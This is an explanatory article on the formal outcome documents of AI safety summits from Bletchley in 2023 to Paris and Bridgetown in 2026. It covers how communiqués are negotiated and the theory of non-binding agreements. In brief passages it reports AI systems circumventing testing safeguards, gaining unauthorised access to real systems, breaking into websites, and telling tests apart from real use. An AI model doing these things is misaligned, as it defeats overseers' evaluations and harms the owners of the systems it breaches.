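# Formal outcome documents at leader-level AI safety summits

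## Summit outcome documents and the AI summits since 2023

A summit outcome document is a text in which the host or participants of an international meeting record what they discussed, agreed or promised. Governments have regularly produced such documents on artificial intelligence since November 2023, when the United Kingdom invited ministers, heads of government and company executives to the first AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park. Later meetings in Seoul, Paris and New Delhi each produced a declaration or statement. None of these texts is legally binding, and officials and researchers disagree about whether leaders should keep negotiating them.

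Two meetings in November 2026 produced different kinds of outcome document. On 9 November President Emmanuel Macron of France gathered around 50 leaders, executives, researchers and experts in Paris and by video link, as NDTV reported in *Emmanuel Macron Warns Of AI Risks, Seeks Stronger Safety Measures*. The meeting ended with a declaration signed by nine governments and nine companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, according to the Dutch government's copy, Government.nl's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026). On 23 November the United Nations and Barbados held the Bridgetown Special Summit on AI Safety. Its organisers expected pledges and calls to action but planned no negotiated outcome, according to a UN News report in Global Issues' *Bridgetown AI summit to tackle safety as risks outpace capacity to respond* (2026). The summit closed with a statement by the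 two hosts alone, which Berliner Zeitung's *Größter Machttransfer in der Geschichte der Menschheit* described as a political appeal without firm funding.

The Paris signatories made promises that outsiders can later compare with their conduct, but neither the United States nor China signed. At Bridgetown, no government had to accept or reject any of the text, so the hosts were free to ask for a lot, but no government is accountable for how those requests are answered. Every host planning the next summit faces the practical question of whether leaders should sign a negotiated text, and what they gain or lose by doing so.

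### Who speaks in each kind of document

The communiqué takes the most work of any kind of outcome document. All the participating governments negotiate it line by line and issue it in their joint name, so any one delegation can delay agreement on a sentence. The G7 and the G20, both groups of large economies, usually aim to end their summits with a communiqué.

Texts titled "declaration" are produced in different ways. Some are communiqués with a grander title. Others start with one or two governments that write a text and then seek other signatories, and these represent only those who sign. Norway and Finland launched a text of this second kind on 21 September 2026, *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026), with 22 first signatories and an invitation to leaders of other countries to join. (A frontier model is an AI model at or near the highest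 level of capability at a given time.) The signatories of the Paris declaration of November 2026 use "we" in some passages. In others they divide the promises between "policy makers" and "developers of frontier models", because both heads of government and company executives signed it.

A chair's statement is issued by the host alone. Participants need not approve it, so the host can record a disagreement, omit one, or slightly overstate the agreement. The closing text at Bridgetown was a chair's statement. A readout is one government's own account of a meeting, which the other side has not agreed, and two readouts of the same conversation often differ in what they mention. Macron's post after the Paris meeting is close to a readout. He wrote that he had obtained commitments from everyone on three priorities. But the French presidency's list of participants, as relayed in ABC Color's *Macron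 reúne a gobiernos y empresas tecnológicas para impulsar la seguridad* (2026), included the US Treasury secretary, and the United States did not sign, so "everyone" can only have meant everyone who signed.

A voluntary commitment is a promise that a company or government makes about its own conduct. The best-known example in this field is the Frontier AI Safety Commitments of May 2024, or Seoul commitments, in which 16 AI companies promised to publish how they would measure and manage severe risks from their models. The British and South Korean governments announced the commitments but were not parties to them. According to ABC Color, the French presidency presented the Paris text of 2026 as the first declaration to bring together company commitments to a coordinated international response. The Seoul commitments are two and a half years older, and the Paris signatories cite them. The new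 element in Paris was that companies and governments signed the same document.

Titles are a poor guide to these documents. The French presidency published the November text as the *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026), but the signatories refer to it in the body as "this declaration", and the Dutch foreign ministry filed it under "diplomatic statement". France called the text of its February 2025 summit a statement, while the Prime Minister of Canada described it to Canadians as a "joint Leaders' Declaration". It is more useful to know who wrote a text, who could have blocked a sentence in it, and whose names appear under it.

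None of these documents is a treaty. The 1969 Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties defines a treaty as a written agreement between states governed by international law, which in practice means that the states intended to take on legal duties. Many treaties also need domestic ratification, often with a parliamentary vote, and the UN Charter requires member states to register their treaties with the United Nations. Summit texts normally skip these steps, and a company cannot become a party to a treaty between states by signing alongside government leaders.

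However, a document's title does not determine whether it is legally binding. Greece argued before the International Court of Justice that a 1975 joint communiqué obliged Turkey to accept the Court's jurisdiction over a dispute about the Aegean seabed. In 1978 the Court found that a communiqué could be a binding agreement, but that the wording and circumstances of this one did not commit Turkey to what Greece claimed. Governments that want no legal duty therefore try to make that clear. In New Delhi in February 2026, the participating countries "took note" of a charter on access to AI resources as a "voluntary and non-binding framework", according to the Indian state broadcaster's report *India-AI Impact Summit concludes with adoption of New Delhi Declaration* (News On AIR, 2026). Lawyers call such written commitments between states soft law. A government that breaks one may lose credibility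 or an ally's goodwill, but no other government can take it to court over the breach.

### How officials write a communiqué

The G7 and the G20 have the most settled procedure for producing outcome documents, and the hosts of AI summits borrow from it to varying degrees. Officials from the host government choose the themes, send an outline to the other governments months ahead and then write a full first draft, often called the zero draft. Writing the draft gives the host an advantage, because other delegations must work and call in favours to remove a sentence from it.

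The draft then goes to the sherpas, the officials who negotiate a summit's agenda and text for their leaders. They meet several times before the summit. Between meetings they take the draft home, where the foreign ministry, the finance ministry and the security services may each want different changes, so a sherpa often negotiates with colleagues as well as with other governments.

Delegations submit amendments, and the host combines them into a single text with square brackets around disputed wording. A hypothetical draft might read, "Developers [shall] [should] [are encouraged to] allow independent testing before release [where appropriate]." Each bracket marks an objection from at least one government. The sherpas resolve it by choosing one of the options, trading it for a concession on another bracket, finding a vaguer word that each side can interpret in its own way, or cutting the sentence.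 Passages without brackets also stay provisional until the end, because a delegation that loses on one paragraph may reopen another.

Some disputed text usually remains in brackets when the leaders arrive, and the sherpas negotiate it into the last night. Leaders tend to bargain over wording themselves only when their sherpas have failed to agree. At the G20 summit in New Delhi in September 2023, the hardest paragraphs concerned the war in Ukraine. Amitabh Kant, India's sherpa, said afterwards that settling them took more than 200 hours of negotiation, 300 bilateral meetings and 15 drafts.

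Leaders can endorse a summit document in minutes. The host presents the text at or near the closing session and publishes it if no one objects. G7 and G20 leaders do not normally sign their communiqués, and a leader can withdraw consent as easily as give it. President Donald Trump withdrew his in June 2018, when he left the G7 summit in Charlevoix, Canada, and announced from his aircraft that he had told his officials not to endorse the communiqué.

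If disputed text remains in brackets, the host can drop the paragraph, print a dissent, issue a chair's statement, or release the text in the name of those willing to support it. India combined two of these options at the G20 finance ministers' meeting in Bengaluru in February 2023, issuing a chair's summary with a footnote recording that Russia and China did not agree to two paragraphs.

A host can also avoid most of the negotiation by circulating a finished text. Leaders could add their names to the Norwegian and Finnish call after its launch, but its wording was already fixed. This is much faster than agreeing on a communiqué, but a hesitant government cannot bargain for changes and must either sign or stay out.

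### Leaders' sessions and ministers' sessions

Many summits hold one session for heads of state and government and another for ministers, and the two can produce different texts with different signatories. Heads of government can commit a whole administration and overrule a reluctant ministry, but they usually have little time for the details. Ministers have less authority but know the subject better, and hosts tend to invite more countries to ministerial sessions.

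The Seoul summit in May 2024 had separate sessions for leaders and ministers. GZERO Media's *Bletchley leaders gather in Seoul* described the event beforehand as a "mini summit" with many delegates attending virtually, and Justin Trudeau, then Canada's prime minister, was one of the leaders who did so. On 21 May, the leaders met by video and adopted the Seoul Declaration, backed by ten countries and the European Union, with an annexed statement of intent on cooperation in AI safety science. On 22 May, ministers met in person and issued the Seoul Ministerial Statement, backed by 27 countries and the European Union. China joined neither the declaration nor the ministerial statement. A third document contained commitments by companies, and no government signed it. Statements about what "Seoul" agreed are therefore unclear unless they specify which of the three texts they refer to.

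The Bletchley summit produced a separate outcome on each of its two days. *UN chief leads calls for ‘united’ response to AI threats*, an AFP report published by Prothom Alo, describes both. On the first day, 28 countries and the European Union signed a declaration that acknowledged the need for international action. On the second, the British prime minister Rishi Sunak, US Vice President Kamala Harris and other Western leaders met largely behind closed doors. China attended the first day but was not invited to these more sensitive talks. Governments from the G7 and the EU, with Australia, South Korea and Singapore, then agreed with leading AI companies to test new models before and after release. The British government published this agreement as a chair's statement.

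Even well-informed observers have confused the broad declaration with the narrower arrangement on testing. *The UK AI Safety Summit Opened a New Chapter in AI Diplomacy* (Cuéllar, 2023) describes a single "joint commitment" by 28 governments and leading companies to safety tests before release, and counts China among its signatories. Cuéllar was president of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a research institute that had a seat in the closing session. The AFP account is more accurate because it separates the declaration from the testing arrangement, in which China took no part.

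The label "leader-level" also applies only loosely in some cases. The Bletchley Declaration was issued on a day when ministers or officials represented most governments. Three of the 22 original signatories of the Norwegian and Finnish call, those for Bahrain, Türkiye and the United Arab Emirates, were foreign ministers.

### The record from Bletchley to Bridgetown

Counts of signatories vary by date and source. For the Paris summit of February 2025, The Brussels Times' *Paris Summit* gave 58 countries, ThePrint's *Sharpening divide over global governance of AI* gave 60 countries and organisations, and Aktuálně.cz's *USA a Británie na summitu v Paříži nepodepsaly deklaraci o umělé inteligenci* gave 61 countries. Part of the difference is probably due to whether newsrooms counted the European Union and other organisations as countries. The New Delhi declaration had 88 signatories, including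 international organisations, on 21 February 2026, the day after the summit closed. India's National e-Governance Division later published a note titled *More countries join the New Delhi Declaration on AI Impact*, so 88 is a minimum.

The texts of autumn 2026 also gained supporters after their release. The 22 first signatories of the Norwegian and Finnish call represented 20 countries and the European Commission. By 20 November, 32 states and the Commission had signed, according to UN News. For the Paris declaration, even the lists of supporters from the first days differ. The Canadian prime minister's office named six governments, ten companies and four civil-society bodies, according to Haber's *Yapay zeka güvenliği için ülkeler ve teknoloji devleri güçlerini birleştirdi* (2026). The Dutch government's list adds Japan, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom but omits the Japanese company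 Sakana AI and all civil-society bodies. UN News reported 17 states and 10 developers by 20 November. Three days later, in a video message to the Bridgetown summit, Macron spoke of 18 heads of state and government and 11 AI leaders, according to *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global AI Safety Framework*, an RTTNews report. The table gives the count nearest to each text's release, with a later figure where one exists.

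| Date | Place | Level | Text and form | Signatories | United States signed | China signed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 November 2023 | Bletchley Park | Mostly ministers and officials | Bletchley Declaration (joint declaration) | 28 countries and the EU | Yes | Yes |
| 2 November 2023 | Bletchley Park | Leaders and company heads | Statement on safety testing (chair's statement) | None; the host issued it | Took part | Not invited |
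| 21 May 2024 | Seoul, by video | Leaders | Seoul Declaration (joint declaration) | 10 countries and the EU | Yes | No |
| 21 May 2024 | Seoul | Companies | Frontier AI Safety Commitments (voluntary commitments) | 16 companies, later 20 | Companies only | Companies only |
| 22 May 2024 | Seoul | Ministers | Seoul Ministerial Statement (joint statement) | 27 countries and the EU | Yes | No |
| 10–11 February 2025 | Paris | Leaders | Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable AI for People and the Planet (joint statement) | 58 to 61, by press counts | No | Yes |
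| 16–20 February 2026 | New Delhi | Leaders and ministers | New Delhi Declaration on AI Impact (joint declaration) | 88 countries and organisations, later more | Yes | Yes |
| 9 November 2026 | Paris and by video | Leaders and company heads | Paris Declaration, or Paris Call, on AI safety and security (open declaration) | 9 governments and 9 companies; 18 leaders and 11 AI leaders by 23 November | Not on the first list | Not on the first list |
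| 23 November 2026 | Bridgetown and by video | UN Secretary-General, Barbados's prime minister, ministers and experts | Call from Bridgetown (hosts' statement) | None; there was no text to sign | Not applicable | Not applicable |

The table excludes meetings where AI was one of several subjects. One of these was the G7 summit at Evian, where political leaders met the heads of AI companies on 17 June 2026. ABC Color treats the November meeting in Paris as a continuation of that summit.

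The United States and China have both signed two of the summit texts, those from Bletchley and New Delhi. Of the two countries, only the United States signed in Seoul, and only China signed in Paris in 2025. A long list of signatories is weak evidence of agreement about safety in particular. The New Delhi Declaration, which has the longest list, deals largely with economic growth and sharing the benefits of AI, and trustworthy AI is one of its seven themes.

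### The return to safety in autumn 2026

Seven months after New Delhi, a run of incidents made safety the main subject again. The leaders who signed the Norwegian and Finnish call wrote that AI systems had recently circumvented testing safeguards, exploited vulnerabilities and gained unauthorised access to real-world systems. They added that leading scientists and executives were warning that development could outpace the ability to manage its risks. Asianet Newsable's *UN Chief Welcomes Call for Control of Frontier AI Models by Finland* reports that on 16 September the UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, named "runaway artificial intelligence", the climate crisis and deepening inequality as three existential threats. Amandeep Singh Gill, the UN's envoy for digital technologies, counted 135 leaders who raised concerns about AI at the General Assembly that month, compared with three in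 2017. The Security Council held a meeting on the subject on 23 September. Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* noted that Britain, France, the United States and China were missing from the Norwegian and Finnish call at its launch. Britain and France signed the Paris declaration seven weeks later.

There are four main views of what leaders should do with this attention. Some diplomats and researchers want them to negotiate a common text, because only a leader can commit a whole government and a deadline forces officials to settle their differences. Others want leaders to meet and talk without negotiating a text. Cuéllar admired what Bletchley produced but thought the relationships and trust built around it were arguably as consequential as the commitments. Macron's approach in November 2026 was a text for those willing to agree to it. He wants to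 give it some force, and told the Bridgetown summit that agreeing to the Paris principles should be a condition for access to markets. Advocates of binding rules doubt that any voluntary text will restrain the companies. Matthias Spielkamp of the Berlin campaign group AlgorithmWatch, quoted in cash.ch's *Staatschefs fordern strenge Kontrolle hochentwickelter KI*, warned that a worldwide agreement would take years to negotiate while the companies carried on. He called for strict enforcement of existing European and American law, with heavy fines or prison for executives.

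These views rest partly on values and partly on claims about how summits work, and four of those claims can be tested against evidence. People disagree about whether a text negotiated by many governments still contains wording worth signing, and whether governments and companies then do what they signed. People who have prepared summits also disagree about whether a planned text, with its agenda and public expectations, helps leaders reach agreement or hinders them. The fourth dispute is about what summits leave behind, above all working groups, which are standing groups of officials or experts that continue a summit's work. These groups may build up knowledge or merely duplicate one another. The AI summits are too recent to settle all of this, but leaders faced the same choices at earlier summits on the world economy (Rambouillet, 1975), nuclear arms (Reykjavik, 1986), climate (Copenhagen,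 2009) and nuclear materials (the Nuclear Security Summits, 2010 to 2016).

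## The case for a text negotiated by leaders

Governments spend months negotiating a communiqué that no court will enforce, so supporters of the practice have to explain why it is worth the effort. They can draw on political science research that long predates the AI summits.

### Why governments negotiate non-binding texts

Lipson (1991), in *Why are some international agreements informal?*, argued that governments sign treaties to make their promises more credible, because a country that breaks a treaty damages its reputation. An informal agreement carries less of that risk. Governments can also conclude it quickly, avoid a ratification vote, and change it or withdraw later. Informal agreements may still cover grave subjects, such as the one the United States and the Soviet Union used to end the Cuban missile crisis of 1962. For AI, the main advantage is speed, since a treaty can take years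 to enter into force and companies release more capable models every few months.

Kenneth Abbott and Duncan Snidal developed the distinction in *Hard and Soft Law in International Governance* (2000). They compared agreements by how strongly the parties bind themselves, how precise the wording is, and how much power the parties give a third party to interpret and apply the terms. Hard law is strong in all three respects, and an agreement becomes softer as it weakens in any of them. Soft terms are easier to negotiate and leave governments more control over their decisions. Abbott and Snidal thought soft terms suited subjects where governments cannot yet foresee how an obligation will affect them, because officials can learn from a loose arrangement before they tighten it.

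A second body of theory covers the domestic side of the bargaining. Putnam (1988), in *Diplomacy and domestic politics*, described leaders as playing two games at once, one against foreign leaders and one against the ministers, legislators and interest groups who can block a deal at home. He called all the agreements that the people at home would accept a "win-set". Two governments can reach a deal only if their win-sets overlap. Fewer people have to accept a text that needs no parliamentary vote, so an overlap is more likely.

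Putnam's main example was the Bonn economic summit of 1978. President Jimmy Carter promised to let American oil prices rise to the world level, West Germany promised a fiscal stimulus worth about 1 per cent of its national product, and Japan promised to aim for faster growth. In each government, some officials already wanted the policy that foreigners were demanding but could not win the argument alone. The summit bargain strengthened them because they could now show what their country would get in return. Putnam thought that none of the three governments would have changed its policy as much without the negotiation.

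Other historians and political scientists have questioned how far this generalises. Milne's *The 1968 Paris peace negotiations* (2011) used archival research to challenge Putnam's theory. Bonn shows that a negotiated text can shift domestic policy, but one success cannot show how often that happens.

### How the British government negotiated the Bletchley Declaration

When Sunak's government announced the first AI summit in June 2023, it gave few details of what the meeting should achieve. The Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a British research organisation, held a small expert workshop on the question without government involvement. In *What Should the Global Summit on AI Safety Try to Accomplish?*, Garfinkel and Heim sorted the participants' suggestions into six groups. The first was shared commitments and consensus statements from states, and they suggested that governments should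 at least acknowledge extreme safety risks as a global priority. The other five were to prepare the ground for new international institutions, promote British AI policy, obtain commitments from companies, improve understanding of the risks and agree to meet every year.

Several participants also thought the summit might be a brief opportunity to involve China. The G7 and the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy democracies, would probably exclude it. These participants argued that China was more likely to adopt rules it had helped to write, and that its policy would become harder to influence as it developed its own regulations. One participant opposed inviting China because its presence could make the summit less productive. Garfinkel and Heim added that China's presence might deter other guests and make some subjects harder to discuss freely, although smaller side meetings could reduce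 these problems. The British government later took much the same approach with its two-day format.

In August 2023 Sunak appointed Matt Clifford, a technology investor, and Jonathan Black, who had been Britain's sherpa for the G7 and G20, to lead the negotiations. The government published five objectives in September, beginning with a shared understanding of the risks of frontier AI and the need for action. James Cleverly, then foreign secretary, visited Beijing at the end of August, and Sunak invited China despite objections within his party, including from his predecessor Liz Truss. The government published the Declaration on the first day of the summit, so officials must have settled nearly all the wording with the other capitals, including Beijing, before ministers arrived.

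Neither the British nor the Chinese government has published a record of the bargaining, so outsiders can only infer the concessions from the final text. In *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (UK government, 2023), the signatories accept that national approaches may differ and welcome policies that help developing countries build their own AI capacity. Both points probably made it easier for China and developing countries to sign. According to the UK government's closing summary, participants also raised "more ambitious policies" and would return to them at the summits in South Korea and France.

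Sunak (2023), in *Prime Minister's speech at the AI Safety Summit*, told delegates that those who had opposed inviting China were wrong, as were those who had thought an agreement with it impossible. Cuéllar called the outcome a "major diplomatic breakthrough" because Britain had brought the United States, the EU, China and large developing countries such as Brazil, India and Indonesia into one agreement while these governments were also dealing with wars in Ukraine and the Middle East. He considered their support for an international panel of scientists even more important.

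His judgement should be discounted somewhat, because he wrongly assumed that China had signed the testing agreement, and the breakthrough looks smaller without its signature. He was also assessing a project that his own institute had helped to shape, since Carnegie staff had worked with the British government on parts of the summit and argued for the panel. Chatham House's *The UK AI summit can succeed by generating momentum for effective governance* (2023), published a week before the meeting, set a more modest standard. It ruled out a new regulatory framework and defined success as a shared understanding of the major risks, help for governments that lacked knowledge of AI, and a continuing process with a prominent role for countries outside the main AI powers. The Declaration clearly met the first condition, at least on paper.

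### Five ways a text could change what governments do

A negotiated text forces ministries to settle their positions by a fixed date. Several ministries usually share responsibility for AI, including those for industry, defence and foreign affairs, and they can postpone a disagreement as long as nobody needs an answer. Negotiations require one because the delegation must accept or reject particular sentences. Many governments had little to start from in 2023. Cuéllar noted that many of the digital ministers at Bletchley were the first in their countries to hold such a post.

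He also credited the summit with speeding up decisions elsewhere. Shortly before it, the White House issued an executive order that required certain companies to report training runs and test results to the government. The G7 released a draft code of conduct for AI developers, and the UN appointed a panel of experts to advise the secretary-general. The timing fits his claim, but the G7 had been working on AI since May. None of these measures depended on the text of the Declaration, so a summit without a text might have sped them up just as much.

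A leader's signature can also give officials a mandate. Civil servants who work on AI safety compete with the rest of government for staff and money, and a promise by their own prime minister gives them a strong argument. The Paris declaration of November 2026 contains several such promises. According to ABC Color, the signatories agreed to publish the non-sensitive results of model evaluations in standard formats and to collect them in a public repository. The governments among them also plan secure channels for whistleblowers to report systemic risks. A Dutch or Japanese official who wants to set up such a channel can now cite a commitment by their own leader. The declaration is less than a month old, so it is too early to know whether this will persuade finance ministries.

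Shared terms help in later negotiations because officials can start from wording that their governments have already accepted. The Bletchley signatories agreed on a description of frontier AI and named misuse and loss of control among its dangers. Officials preparing a later meeting could discuss what to do about those dangers without first arguing over whether they belonged on the agenda. The UN has used earlier texts in a similar way. According to HeadTopics' *UN Secretary-General to Host AI Safety Summit in Barbados*, Gill said before the Bridgetown summit that it would build on the Norwegian and Finnish call and the Paris declaration. The summit would then open discussion of a UN framework to help countries manage AI risk. However, only willing governments had signed those two texts, so the example supports written agreements in general more than communiqués.

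A public promise gives critics something to cite against the government that made it. Lipson's theory complicates this argument, because he thought governments choose informal agreements partly to make their promises less visible. But a communiqué is as public as a treaty, even though it is informal in law, which may be one reason sherpas fight so hard over verbs. The British government reported the results of the Bletchley summit to Parliament within a week (UK Parliament, *Update on the AI Safety Summit*, 2023), and members could then ask ministers about specific undertakings.

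The American record is less encouraging. According to the British hosts, the United States was among the countries that agreed at Bletchley to support an international scientific report on AI. In February 2026 the report's chair confirmed that the US government had commented on drafts of the second edition but declined to back the final version. The Trump administration had by then replaced the Biden administration, and it faced no obvious consequences for dropping its predecessor's commitment.

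Finally, a negotiated text can bring in a rival power. China has little reason to accept standards that the G7 wrote without it, but it can sign a declaration that its own officials helped to draft. Soft law makes this easier, because neither side has to submit to inspection or trust the other to obey a court. The United States and China both signed the declaration at Bletchley, but of the two, only China signed at the Paris summit of February 2025. Aktuálně.cz reported that the US vice president, JD Vance, warned in Paris against regulation that would hold back the technology and objected to what he saw as ideological interference in AI systems. A host can reword a sentence that a government objects to, but it can do much less when the government distrusts the whole purpose of the text.

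### From Bletchley to the International AI Safety Report

The International AI Safety Report is a regular review of research on what advanced AI systems can do, what risks they pose and how developers and governments can manage those risks. It is probably the most durable result of the Bletchley summit. Supporters of negotiated texts can reasonably cite it as evidence for their case, though its origins are more complicated than that suggests.

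In the week before the summit, Sunak proposed a global expert panel modelled on the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the UN body that assesses climate science for governments. Chatham House made the same comparison at the time, and noted that critics faulted the IPCC for being slow and for issuing findings that were not binding.

On 1 November the signatories of the Bletchley Declaration promised to build a "shared scientific and evidence-based understanding" of frontier risks. They also resolved to support an international network of AI safety research. The Declaration does not mention a report, a panel or a chair.

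The British government announced the commission a day later in a chair's statement, *'State of the Science' Report to Understand Capabilities and Risks* (UK government, 2023). The countries at Bletchley had agreed to support a report, and Britain had commissioned Yoshua Bengio to chair it. Bengio is a Canadian computer scientist who won the Turing Award, the highest prize in his field. Those countries would nominate representatives to an advisory panel, and Britain would provide the secretariat. The writers would summarise existing research, make no policy recommendations and publish before the next summit. The British government described all this as part of the Declaration's commitment to scientific cooperation.

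Bengio's team published an interim version in May 2024, just before the Seoul summit, and the first full edition in January 2025, just before the Paris summit. The full edition drew on 100 experts from 33 countries and intergovernmental organisations, according to *Princeton SPIA Experts Contribute to Global Report on AI Safety* (Ali, 2025). Two shorter updates followed, and the second full edition appeared in February 2026, ahead of the New Delhi summit.

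A phrase in a declaration can guide later work. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) limited the second edition, *International AI Safety Report 2026*, to risks that arise at the frontier of AI capabilities, and quoted the Bletchley Declaration to explain this focus. They left out bias, privacy, copyright and environmental effects, which the 2025 edition had covered, partly to avoid duplicating the work of a new UN panel. They also reported that testing before release had become less reliable, because models more often distinguish a test from real use. Governments had no control over such conclusions, since the writers had full discretion over the content and the nominated panel gave only technical feedback. In Abbott and Snidal's terms, the governments combined a good deal of delegation with almost no binding obligations, which is unusual.

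The membership of the panel is the strongest evidence that the summit mattered. The chair's statement of 2023 named 29 countries and the European Union. By 2026, 28 of the 29, including China, still had a nominee on the panel, and only the United States had left. The panel had also gained the UN, the OECD and New Zealand, which joined the Bletchley Declaration in October 2024. Few voluntary arrangements keep nearly all their members through more than two years of elections and changes of government, though nominating one adviser requires little of a government.

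Accounts differ on who commissioned the International AI Safety Report. Bengio and colleagues refer to a mandate from world leaders at Bletchley. PR Newswire's *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks* (2026), a press release for the second edition, names only the British government. The two accounts are compatible, since Britain commissioned the work and other governments agreed to support it. But those governments agreed through a text that only Britain issued.

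### Whether a letter would have been enough

A sceptic can object that Britain did not need a summit text. Sunak had the idea before the other governments signed anything, his government chose the chair, and British officials have run the secretariat with staff from Mila, Bengio's research institute in Montreal. Sunak could have commissioned the report from Bengio and asked other governments for nominees by letter.

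The first of those letters would certainly have worked. Any government can pay scientists to review research, and people would have read a British report by Bengio because of his reputation. It is less clear whether the requests for nominees would have worked. A ministry in Beijing or Jakarta can leave a letter from London unanswered for months without anyone else noticing. At Bletchley, governments faced the request in front of one another, soon after they had endorsed the general aim, and Sunak announced that every country had committed to nominating experts. China's participation in particular seems less likely without the summit, because Chinese officials would have had to join a British project they had no part in shaping.

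This only partly answers the objection, because it shows the value of the meeting more clearly than the value of the negotiated Declaration. Sunak might have obtained the same nominations by asking for them at a summit that produced only a chair's statement. Supporters of a communiqué can reply that China might have stayed away or sent someone more junior without a text it could influence and sign. Garfinkel and Heim's point about co-authorship makes that plausible, but nothing in the public record confirms it. On the available evidence, the report would probably have existed without the Declaration, though perhaps with a different scope and fewer governments behind it.

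The UN's scientific panel on AI supports the case for negotiated texts more strongly. World leaders explicitly committed to creating it in the Global Digital Compact, which they adopted in September 2024 as part of a longer agreement at the UN's Summit of the Future. The General Assembly set it up by resolution in August 2025. By the summer of 2026 its first report had informed a meeting of all 193 UN member states in Geneva, according to Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide*. The UN panel answers to far more governments than Bengio's panel, but it took nearly two years to produce a report. Britain moved faster by deciding the details of Bengio's panel itself, and his team published an interim report within seven months.

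### What supporters should expect to see

If the case for a communiqué is sound, negotiating one should have visible effects that a meeting alone would not. Governments should change or settle their policies in the weeks before the text is due, and some of the final wording should go further than the more reluctant ministries wanted. If every disputed sentence is too vague to require any ministry to change anything, the deadline has produced a text without changing policy.

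The effects should also last beyond the summit. Officials should receive staff, money or legal powers for tasks that their leaders endorsed, and later negotiators should reuse agreed terms and add more precise commitments to them. In *Goals for the Second AI Safety Summit*, Garfinkel, Anderljung and colleagues judged Bletchley "largely a success" but thought this progress could stall. The Declaration contained little on how future summits would pursue its aims, and they wanted the next communiqué to set more detailed goals. They also recommended yearly updates of the scientific report, regular company reports on safety practices, and a working group on whether the world needs new institutions. Without visible progress, they warned, governments would send less senior people and sign weaker commitments, and each would do less because the others were doing little.

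Supporters should also expect signatories to keep their promises more often than similar governments that did not sign, and to be somewhat embarrassed or lose some influence when they break them. They should expect a rival power that signs to take part in the technical work that follows, as China has done on Bengio's panel. If governments sign and then behave as they would have anyway, the months of negotiation are hard to justify.

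## The case for meeting without a negotiated text

Several leaders who hosted summits came to believe that negotiating a communiqué damaged the meeting itself. They wanted heads of government to meet in a small group and talk freely. In its purest form, this kind of summit has a loose agenda, ends without an agreed text and creates no new working groups.

### What leaders gain by leaving out the text

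Although sherpas do most of the drafting, a communiqué changes what leaders do when they meet. Each leader arrives briefed on which sentences to defend. A president who might have asked a counterpart what worried her about AI reads out a national position instead. Settling any paragraphs still in dispute then leaves less time for private conversation.

Privacy also makes it easier to compromise. Stasavage (2004), in *Open-Door or Closed-Door?*, used a formal model to explain why negotiators who bargain in public may take a hard line to prove their loyalty to people at home, even when they privately favour a deal. A leader whose concessions will appear in a published text has a similar reason to refuse to compromise. In private, she could admit that her government did not know how to test the latest AI models.

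Leaders may learn things from each other that they would not learn from a document. Hall and Yarhi-Milo (2012), in *The Personal Touch*, argued that leaders rely heavily on personal impressions when they judge whether a rival is sincere. Ronald Reagan came to trust Mikhail Gorbachev in this way. A long conversation gives a leader more evidence about the other person, but the leader can still misjudge them, as Neville Chamberlain did when he put too much faith in Adolf Hitler's word after meeting him in 1938.

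A loose agenda is especially appealing for a summit on AI, because companies may release several new models between when officials fix the themes and when leaders meet. An agenda written for the New Delhi summit in February 2026 would have been badly out of date by September, when leaders at the UN General Assembly were worried about AI agents that had broken into websites.

Finally, meeting without a negotiated text avoids public refusals to sign one. Much of the coverage of the Paris summit in February 2025 concerned the American and British refusal to sign its statement. Without a statement, Vance would still have attacked regulation, but reporters would have had no list of signatories to check for missing countries. The drawback is that a summit with no text to agree on also lacks a clear standard of its own for success.

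Hardly anyone seems to have made the full case for leaders to meet on AI without a negotiated text. The nearest arguments concern talks between the United States and China. Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026), in *Before the first AI crisis*, called for the two governments to form "a habit of talking". Chow (2026), in *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests*, reported former American officials' view that such talks would give Washington insight into China's advances and vulnerabilities. These are good reasons for regular contact, but they do not show that a negotiated text would hinder it. The evidence for that has to come mainly from older summits.

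### Rambouillet and the early economic summits

The G7 began as an attempt to escape official diplomacy. In 1973 Valéry Giscard d'Estaing and Helmut Schmidt, then the finance ministers of France and West Germany, met their American and British counterparts for an informal talk in the White House library. The participants became known as the Library Group. In May 1974 Giscard became president and Schmidt became chancellor. They wanted heads of government to talk in the same way about inflation, oil prices and the collapse of fixed exchange rates.

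In November 1975 Giscard invited the leaders of the United States, West Germany, Britain, Japan and Italy to the château of Rambouillet, outside Paris. He kept the delegations small, with each leader bringing a foreign minister and a finance minister. *Hanging Together* (1984), a history of these meetings by Putnam and the British diplomat Nicholas Bayne, traces the founders' preference for private talk back to the Library Group.

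The six governments nevertheless issued a declaration of 15 paragraphs. In its most important passage, they welcomed a rapprochement between France and the United States, which had argued for years over exchange rates. Two treasury officials, Jacques de Larosière for France and Edwin Yeo for the United States, had worked out its substance before the summit. Finance ministers used it in January 1976 to agree on new rules for the International Monetary Fund.

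Rambouillet therefore supports the format less than its reputation suggests. The leaders' private conversation may have helped them trust one another, but officials worked out the lasting result in detail, and the leaders endorsed it in writing.

Putnam and Bayne contrasted the founders' idea with the Carter administration's preferred view that summits should be a regular, thoroughly prepared institution in which leaders could coordinate their policies. The greatest success of this approach was the 1978 Bonn bargain over oil prices and growth, which would have been very difficult to arrange in a weekend of unprepared conversation.

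### How the G7 moved away from long communiqués

Preparation made summit texts longer, and some leaders tried to reverse the trend. John Major, then Britain's prime minister, wrote to the other G7 leaders in 1992 to ask for simpler and less formal summits. Tony Blair held the 1998 Birmingham summit without foreign and finance ministers so that leaders could spend more time alone together. Neither effort stopped the growth for long, and by 2023 the Hiroshima summit's communiqué ran to about 40 pages.

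Later hosts had a more urgent reason to cut back after Donald Trump withdrew his consent to the Charlevoix communiqué in June 2018. The dispute overshadowed whatever the leaders had achieved. Macron, who hosted the next summit at Biarritz in August 2019, announced beforehand that he would not seek a traditional communiqué and remarked that nobody read them. He closed the summit with a single page on trade, Iran, Ukraine, Libya and Hong Kong. The leaders also released separate texts on narrower subjects, such as gender equality and partnership with Africa.

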